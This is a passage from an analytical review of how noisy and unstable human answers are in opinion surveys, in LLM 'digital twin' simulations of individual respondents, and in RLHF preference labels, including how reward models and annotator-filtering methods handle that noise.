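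The method assumes that the question is equally reliable each time, that errors in different interviews are unrelated, and that people who change their minds don't tend to drift back. Three interviews can't test these assumptions, because the model has three unknowns and only three correlations to fit. For this reason, Feldman (1989), in *Measuring Issue Preferences*, argued that data from three interviews could not show how well either side's model fitted. He added that the estimates are unreliable. With 500 respondents, a true correlation of 0.49 between the first and third interviews could easily come out as 0.45, which would give an estimated reliability of 0.65, or as 0.52, which would give 0.56.

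### Guesses or slips

Even a perfect estimate of the error doesn't show where it comes from. Suppose that opinion is evenly divided and 23% of people switch sides between any two interviews. This could happen if 46% of people pick a side at random each time, with equal odds, and the rest never change their answer. It could also happen if everyone has a real opinion but gives the wrong answer 13% of the time. Nearly half of the people have no real opinion to learn in the first case, while enough repeated interviews could reveal everyone's opinion in the second.

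Both accounts predict the same results for three interviews, including the result of Converse's test. If nobody's opinion changes, the order of a person's past answers doesn't help predict the next one, so someone who chose A and then B is no more likely to choose B next time than someone who chose B and then A. The test was therefore good evidence that opinions weren't changing, but it couldn't show that the switchers had no opinions. As in the earlier retest example with 82% agreement, telling the two accounts apart takes at least a fourth answer.

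Another test compares people who follow politics closely with people who don't. Vague questions should confuse both groups, while non-attitudes should be more common among people who pay little attention. Such studies have given mixed results.

Later researchers reduced the error by averaging several questions on the same subject. If the answers to one question correlate at 0.4 with their repeats, the average of ten such questions correlates at 0.87 with its repeat, provided the errors are independent. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008 and found that people's positions on broad issues were much more stable than their answers to single questions. But an average over ten questions about taxes measures a general leaning, and the person may still have no opinion about any particular tax.

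Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offered an account between these two, in which people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. On this view, a value learner could still learn the balance of considerations behind people's answers, but shouldn't look for a fixed answer to each question.

### The same question minutes later

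In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), Jenke and King avoid the problem of changing opinions by repeating a question within a single survey. Typically, respondents chose between two invented candidates, answered a few similar questions, and then saw the first pair again. People don't seem to notice the repeat, as none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with this design mentioned it.

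Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked again. Better wording did little to reduce switching. When Jenke and King improved the wording of four questions from a national election survey, switching rose slightly on two and fell slightly on two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Bad wording made a difference only when it was worse than anything they had seen in practice, such as "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?"

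The researchers conclude that most of the instability in survey answers comes from randomness in people, rather than from missing opinions or bad questions. *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, a summary of a talk on this work, describes people as having stable preferences but making errors when they answer.

There is fairly strong evidence that the questions are not the main cause, but the evidence for stable preferences is weaker, because nobody has a settled opinion about a candidate invented for a survey, and many of the choices may have been close. Jenke and King also told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better one, and asked them to vote for four separate offices. In eight such experiments, about half the respondents didn't consistently back the likelier candidate. Jenke and King count this as randomness, but some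 people may have split their votes on purpose, as many of the Los Angeles students did when they knew a lottery question would be repeated.

### Imitating one person

Asking people the same question twice is expensive, and a model that knew a person well enough could perhaps answer for them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by simulating 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story, family, work, health and politics. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

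The researchers gave a language model one person's material, withheld that person's answers to the target questions, and told the model to answer as that person. They measured accuracy as the share of the model's answers that matched the person's first-round answers. The main figure reported is usually this accuracy divided by the person's own retest agreement. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means the simulation matches the person's first answers as well as the person's own answers two weeks later do.

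The first version of the study reported a score of 85% for simulations based on the interviews. Park and colleagues later checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that largely repeated something from the interview. In the revised analysis, the original model, GPT-4o, scores 83%. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores higher, and higher still when also given the person's other survey answers.

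*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. Over about a month, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and background. In a final round, they answered 88 of these questions again, mostly ones from classic experiments on biases in judgment. A language model given a person's other answers predicted their answers to these 88 questions with an average accuracy of 71.7%. Participants' own first answers predicted their repeated answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the simulations, or digital twins, reached about 87.7% of this retest benchmark. More than a dozen variations, including different models, different prompts and some extra training, scored between 68% and 72%.

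### What the ratio hides

A model can get most of the way to a score of 85% or 90% without any information about the individual, so these scores can overstate how much it has learned about that person. The table shows Park and colleagues' results for the General Social Survey. The last column gives each method's improvement over always giving the sample's most common answer, as a share of the improvement needed to match retest agreement.

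| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from age, sex, race and the like | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
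| The person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer to each question scores 75%, and a simulation that knows only a person's demographics barely improves on this. The interview and the survey answers add a lot, but 67% is a fairer measure of their contribution than 92%. Even 67% is generous, because a perfect model could exceed retest agreement.

Twin-2K-500's scoring rule makes high scores even easier to reach. For numerical answers, accuracy is 1 minus the error as a share of the scale. If a person answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 4, the twin scores 67%. A twin that always chose the midpoint would score at least 50%. Random answers averaged 59.2% across the tasks, which is 72% of the retest benchmark. The twins' accuracy was 56% of the way from that of random answers to that of the retest. Toubia and colleagues don't report how accurate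 a population average would have been.

Real changes of opinion also raise the ratio. A simulation only has to match the first-round answers, so its accuracy stays the same when someone later changes their mind, but retest agreement falls. If 3 percentage points of the retest disagreement in Park and colleagues' study were genuine changes, retest agreement without them would be 82.5%, and the best simulation built from prompts would score 88% instead of 92%. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, therefore treat human retest figures as a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are.

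This effect is probably small over two weeks. For 108 of the 131 questions that Park and colleagues could compare, their participants were more consistent than panel respondents interviewed two years apart. Some of that consistency may come from participants remembering their earlier answers, which would move the ratio in the opposite direction.

### How much is about the individual

Park and colleagues tested whether simulations captured individual people by comparing each one with both the person and a generic simulation. They were following up concerns raised by *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), for which participants from Twin-2K-500 and their digital twins had answered the same new questions. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers agreed more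 often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

Correlations across people give a more direct measure, because a model can't raise them by predicting the average answer for everyone. On questions with ordered answers, the best of these prompted simulations correlated at 0.64 with people's answers, while people's first and second answers correlated at 0.76. A perfect model of people's stable opinions would reach √0.76, or 0.87, so noise alone doesn't explain the shortfall. After correcting for noise, Park and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 with the stable part of people's answers. Squaring this gives about 0.55, so the simulation captures a little over half of the stable differences between people. A better model, or more information about each person, might capture the rest.

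The twins built from questionnaires did much worse on their own tasks. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with newer models and got similar accuracies, from 67.8% to 72.0%. But when they tested whether the twins could predict which people would give higher answers to a given question, most correlations were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks the twins did no better than chance. The twins were much better at predicting which questions a given person would answer high or low, though part of that is easy because most people rate some items higher than others.

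Results from the Netherlands are similar. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) simulated members of a Dutch panel whose answers go back years. Without any information about the respondent, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers to the panel's regular questionnaires. Adding a summary of the person's background and past answers, plus the most relevant of those answers, raised this to 53.1%, and the best model tested reached 53.6%. Some of the past answers were given years before the new ones, so some of the mismatches are probably real changes of mind, but the study has no retest to show how many.

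Average accuracy can also hide which people a model predicts badly. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality test as a particular person would, using that person's Facebook posts. Predictions based on the posts weren't consistently better than guesses from general tendencies. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait, for whom a guess of "average" is nearly right.

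### Replacing a new measurement

If a twin captures something about the individual, researchers could survey fewer people and use twins for the rest. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many fewer. The method uses the answers of people who did respond to correct the twins' average error, then uses the twins' predictions for everyone else to make the estimate more precise. If predictions and real answers have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². To make up for a missing 10% of participants, ρ² must therefore exceed 0.10, so the correlation must be above 0.316.

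In an experiment, the correlation has to be measured among people who saw the same version of the question. Otherwise, it could be high because the twins reproduce the difference in answers between the two versions. For 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, the median correlation was 0.028, and the highest was 0.26. At best, using the twins was equivalent to adding about 7% more participants, so they could not make up for a missing 10% in any of the experiments.

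Simulations of individual respondents, or "twins", can show a similar average effect to real people without predicting how each person responds. People become more willing to take risks when a problem describes outcomes as losses instead of gains. The size of this effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins, but the correlation between individual people and their twins was 0.003.

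A personality test may have little to do with how someone responds to the wording of a puzzle, so Wang and colleagues also tried questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, and told the models each person's party. The best model's average correlation was still only 0.22. Park and colleagues' 0.64 is far higher, probably because a person's other attitudes are a good guide to the attitude in question. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.64 would allow savings of up to 41%. The savings would be somewhat smaller in practice because the 0.64 applies to the leanings behind the answers rather than the answers themselves.

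These savings all apply to estimates about a population. A machine that serves one person needs that person's answer, and asking for it takes a few seconds. A person's answers to the same question two weeks apart match 79.5% of the time, while the best simulation matches the person's answer 75.2% of the time.

### Values and answers

A stable answer can be a poor measure of a value. In Jenke and King's example, adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion might make many more people give a pro-life answer, but it would do so in both surveys, so retest agreement would hardly change. A simulation that matched every answer would reproduce the effect of the wording along with the opinion.

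People's descriptions of themselves may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. In the economic games, where participants decided how much real money to share or risk on a stranger, the interviews and surveys didn't make the simulations more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so some of the differences between people were stable. The simulations leaned towards the choice that earns the most money, and richer information about the person didn't correct this.

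Simulations also tend to overstate how closely a person's views on different issues are linked. Bang and colleagues found that when a model knows a person's demographics and party, its answers on unrelated issues are 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Making the answers more random weakens these correlations, but on one model it cut the simulated people's retest reliability to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Real people depart from their party's positions in individual ways that persist when they are asked again. Converse had treated loosely connected opinions as a sign that many people lacked a coherent outlook, but at least some of these individual patterns are stable, and a value learner that removed them as noise would discard real preferences.

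The hardest cases are those where the simulation disagrees with people and might have the better answer. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of participants refused in the first round and about the same share refused weeks later, but only 4% of their simulated twins did. Psychologists usually call the refusal a bias, because people who refuse treat harm from acting as worse than greater harm from doing nothing. Some of them may have misjudged the risks and would be glad for a machine to overrule them. Others may believe, as many philosophers do, that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Both groups give the same answer in both rounds, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the retest or the twins.

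## Inconsistent human judgments in the training of language models

Developers of language models also depend on human answers that sometimes change when the same person is asked again. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers use many of these preference labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

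### From labels to scores

Most reward models use the logit formula, replacing the values of two options with r(A) and r(B), the scores of two responses to a prompt.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, gives the standard training rule. The loss for each label is

−log P(preferred response over the other one)

and training adjusts the scores to make the average loss as small as possible. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour A, the loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above B.

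Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new labels for which the preferred response has the higher score. On this pair, accuracy can't exceed 70% in the long run, even if the model gives exactly the right score difference, 0.85.

Random slips lower the highest possible accuracy and shrink the differences between the reward model's scores. Suppose careful annotators would choose A over B 90% of the time, but slips reverse one label in five. A then gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels, so the highest possible accuracy falls from 90% to 74%. The reward model still ranks A above B, as it would for any rate of slips below one half, but the difference in scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05. Large differences shrink the most. Without slips, a preference that careful annotators express 99% of the time produces a score difference 11 times as large as one they express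 60% of the time, but with these slips the difference is less than six times as large.

An experiment by Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, suggests that reward models can learn rankings despite a good deal of label noise. They replaced a quarter of their training labels with random ones, and their reward model did as well as before on a separate benchmark with unaltered labels. It still learned something useful when half the training labels were random.

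Early projects mostly reported agreement between annotators. In 2022, OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Because these figures compare different people, they don't show how often one person would repeat an answer.

### Disagreement or inconsistency

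If 70% of the labels on a pair of responses favour A, each person may be inconsistent and pick A 70% of the time, or 70% of people may always pick A while the other 30% always pick B. A better record of people's choices would average out the noise in the first case and show two groups who want different things in the second.

One label per person is not enough to distinguish these cases. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives each annotator their own probability of choosing a response and shows that the share of labels favouring that response estimates the average of these probabilities. For a given number of annotators, the sampling error depends only on that average. With 100 annotators, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points in both cases, so the spread of the results does not distinguish them either.

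Asking the same annotators to label an item again helps show whether a 70/30 split comes from wavering or from fixed disagreement. If everyone wavers, choosing one answer 70% of the time, a person's two answers match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, whereas if everyone has a fixed preference, they always match. Even six annotators all repeating their answers would be evidence against wavering, which would produce that result only 4% of the time.

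Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a simple rule for them:

lasting disagreement = (how often two people differ) − (how often one person differs from themselves)

In the example, two people picked at random differ 42% of the time. If one person's two answers differ 20% of the time, the remaining 22 points, a little over half of the disagreement, come from lasting differences between people.

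A third possible cause is indifference, which even repeated labels may not reveal. An annotator who sees no difference between two responses still has to pick one, and may choose at random. Suppose everyone prefers A on 40% of occasions and chooses at random on the other 60%. A gets 40% + 30% = 70% of the labels, and a person's two answers match 58% of the time, just as they would if everyone's real preference varied and favoured A 70% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that letting annotators say "no preference" reveals how common indifference is, and that developers need both repeated labels and this extra option to separate all three causes. They tested the method only on synthetic data that satisfied their assumptions.

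Annotators who remember their first answer will make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Lasting disagreement may also come from a habit, such as always picking the response on the left, and swapping the responses on the repeat exposes that habit. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) swapped the responses in a related task, where annotators rated how similar two responses were. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 repeats.

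### What a single score averages

A reward model's input usually doesn't include who gave a label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences the labels but isn't part of that input, including the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, and random errors of judgment.

A standard reward model trained on unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs of responses, provably ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the others.

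Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most people prefer A to B. If the developers had left C out of the dataset, A would have come first. The majority could also put A first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

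The score is also a poor measure of how much each person cares. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but the low-income users badly need the information. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 to each of the high-income users, who make up 80%, and including it is worth 10 to each of the others. Including it has the higher average value, 2 compared with 0.8. But if everyone picks the response that is better for them, 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, and the reward model scores that response 1.4 higher.

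The labels would be the same whether the information was worth 1 or 100 to the low-income students. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that different underlying rewards can produce the same distribution of labels. Noisy choices would partly show how strong the preferences are, as they did for the tea drinker, but anonymous labels would mix up that strength with the number of people on each side.

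Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one. Their method detected the conflict between annotators' goals in a dataset where some had looked for helpful answers and others for refusals of harmful requests. Choosing cautiously when the range was wide also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. But a wide range doesn't show whether people disagree with one another or individually waver, for the reason Saravanan and colleagues give.

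### A retest of preference labels

Few preference datasets include repeated judgments, but the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) does. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on stored information about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%.

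If all the comparisons were equally noisy, the formula for two options would give a prediction ceiling of

(1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80%

The weakness of this figure is its assumption of equal noise. As in the earlier example with 82% agreement, a mixture of settled answers and coin flips could bring the ceiling down to the agreement itself, here 68%. Splitting the comparisons by how strongly the participant had first preferred one response gives some idea of how much the noise varies:

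| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 59% to 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 74% to 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 68% to 80% |

People seem to waver more when they see only a slight difference, as the logit model predicts, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. If the noise were equal within each group, the overall ceiling would be 79%, so this split alone hardly changes the estimate.

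The small sample is a more serious limitation, because even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which would put the equal-noise ceiling between 69% and 88%. Ten people supplied all the answers, so the real uncertainty is larger. Participants could also answer "about the same", and anyone who moved from "slightly better" to that answer would count as inconsistent without having reversed their preference.

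The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of choices correctly, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. This test used only pairs that people had called "much better" or "much worse", so the relevant range is 74% to 85%. The reward model came close to that range while predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. If tastes differ, its ceiling is lower than the retest suggests, and a model with more information about each person could do better.

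### Answers that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts responses into four types:

- A non-attitude, Converse's term, is an answer with no view behind it.
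- A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and when the wording changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a noise model can handle some constructed preferences. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it may be reasonable to train on those choices as a weak preference for A. But they object that the model would treat a non-attitude the same way, although there is no preference behind it to learn.

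The researchers looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, to show that all four types occur. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

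These proportions are weak evidence about labels in general, because the 44 cases were all chosen for being inconsistent. The researchers also decided partly from the content whether a person could have had a preference. They judged that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. However, participants rated the replies during conversations, and the same "You're welcome!" may deserve a different score after good advice than after bad advice.

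Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. It contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts they considered equivalent. On three such pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Two of the pairs suggest different explanations. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app had nearly the same average rating, 48 and 49, but 22% of raters gave them very different scores, which looks like noise. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65. Random errors would rarely shift the average of about 90 people that much, so the wording must have influenced many of them in the same direction. They may have been swayed by alarming words or seen a real difference between the requests.

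### Whether filtering removes noise or opinions

The paper claims that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. If that is right, developers who ignore inconsistency may be training models on wrong answers to many safety questions.

The paper's appendix gives smaller numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median of their inconsistency measure and compared each half with the full group. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) with only the more consistent half, and for 11 (7%) with only the less consistent half. Together these make 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to add the two comparisons, though only the first measures the effect of filtering out the inconsistent raters.

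Some of those changes would happen with any smaller group. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which opinion is often almost evenly split. If 55 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of them will reverse the majority about 12% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts a random half would have changed.

A more basic problem is that the measure of inconsistency is not a retest. It groups prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculates

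inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

Two people who would repeat every rating exactly can still get different inconsistency scores. In one example, the first person rates by theme, giving every prompt about child harm 90 and every prompt about privacy 40. The second rates by severity, giving the mild prompts in each theme 30 and the serious ones 90. The first person's inconsistency is 0 and the second's is about 1, the value for someone whose ratings ignore the theme. A filter for inconsistency would remove the second person for distinguishing mild prompts from serious ones.

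The filter also removes people who see less harm in the prompts. The more inconsistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and across raters inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with average harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency, but errors that average out to zero wouldn't lower anyone's average. Careless clicking could pull it towards 50, though not by much. Someone who would normally average 65 and rated half the prompts at random would still average 57.5.

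How leniently people rate harm depends partly on who they are. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm scores, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These traits explained only a small part of the variation. Safety models also predicted individual raters' scores better when adjusted to those raters, so the differences between people were not only noise.

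Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits hardly predicted a person's inconsistency, so the filter doesn't single out an obvious demographic group. It could still remove people who share a lenient view but little else. The evidence suggests that at least part of what it removes is opinion. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would show how much, because someone with a settled lenient view would give similar ratings the second time.

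### Noise assumptions behind the remedies

Developers can also keep all the annotators and change how the reward model learns from their judgments. The main methods make different assumptions about noise, which determine how they handle the judgments of someone who consistently prefers the response that most people reject.

| Method | Assumption about noise | Effect on a consistent minority |
|---|---|---|
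| Graded labels | Logit noise of the same size for everyone, and shared meanings for words like "slightly" | Their labels make the majority's preference look weaker |
| Reliability weights | Each comparison has one true answer, which people report with different error rates | They look unreliable |
| Rationality weights | Everyone has the same values, but some follow them less closely | They look irrational, or even hostile |
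| Confidence intervals | One set of scores with logit noise, learned from limited data | They vanish into the average as data accumulate |
| A range of scores | Hidden context changes how people value a response | They widen the range, but so does noise |

Graded labels record how much better one response is than another. Afsharrad and colleagues assume that an annotator perceives the difference in scores plus some logistic noise, then picks a label by comparing the result with a series of cut-offs. If A scores 1 above B and the cut-off for "significantly better" is 2, 27% of annotators would call A significantly better. The cut-offs are learned in training along with the scores.

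Earlier methods set these probabilities by hand. One treated "significantly better" as a 95% chance that the response was the preferred one. In the October retest, "much better" corresponded to at most 85%, though the scale and task were different. Learning the probabilities from data therefore seems sensible.

The main version of the method had the best average score in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. In one comparison, it made 282 errors and a standard reward model made 433. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average size of its errors, in score units, fell by 87%. Part of that drop may only reflect more tightly bunched scores, since each model's scores have their own scale.

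*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that weights comparisons by how reliable the annotators are. The method starts with a guess at the true answer to each comparison. It then estimates how often each annotator is right and uses these estimates to revise the guesses, repeating both steps until the guesses settle. Finally, it drops comparisons that look like ties and gives more weight to those on which reliable annotators agree.

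Language models trained this way scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons with standard training, and slightly lower in the other four. With one method and dataset, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against an older version of GPT-4 rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. On these benchmarks another language model picks the winner, so the gains don't show that the method recovered what the annotators wanted.

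The gains may not come from identifying reliable people either. One of the two datasets doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues used a label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator, and results still improved. The method also classed far more comparisons as ties on both datasets, raising the share from 12% to 29% on the one with real identities. Removing contested comparisons may therefore explain much of the improvement. If people disagree on those comparisons because their tastes differ, the method leaves out the questions on which they most need a say.

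Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the difference in scores by a number for the annotator's rationality, w, which depends on information such as age or education:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (r(A) − r(B))))

A large w means the person nearly always picks the higher-scoring response, a w of zero means they choose at random, and w can also be negative. Suppose most annotators like short answers and one group likes long ones. The formula can fit both by giving short answers higher scores and the group a negative w. Each time someone in the group picks a long answer, that choice then counts as evidence that the short one was better. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, applied to people who may simply have different tastes.

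Liu and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the scores. A cautious system can then choose the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate, and they report that this can improve the responses it selects. *RewardUQ* compared several ways of producing such intervals and found that the size of the reward model and the model it started from affected performance most.

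These intervals mainly measure uncertainty from having too few labels. With 10,000 independent labels on one pair, 70% of them for A, the interval would be very narrow, but the model still could not distinguish 10,000 people who waver from two groups who disagree.

Labels would be more informative if annotators judged some items twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful annotators, because an agreement rate of 80% over 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The 500 repeats in the example would measure average agreement across all annotators to within about 2 points. A "no preference" button would cost even less, and annotators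 would no longer have to invent a preference between equally good answers.
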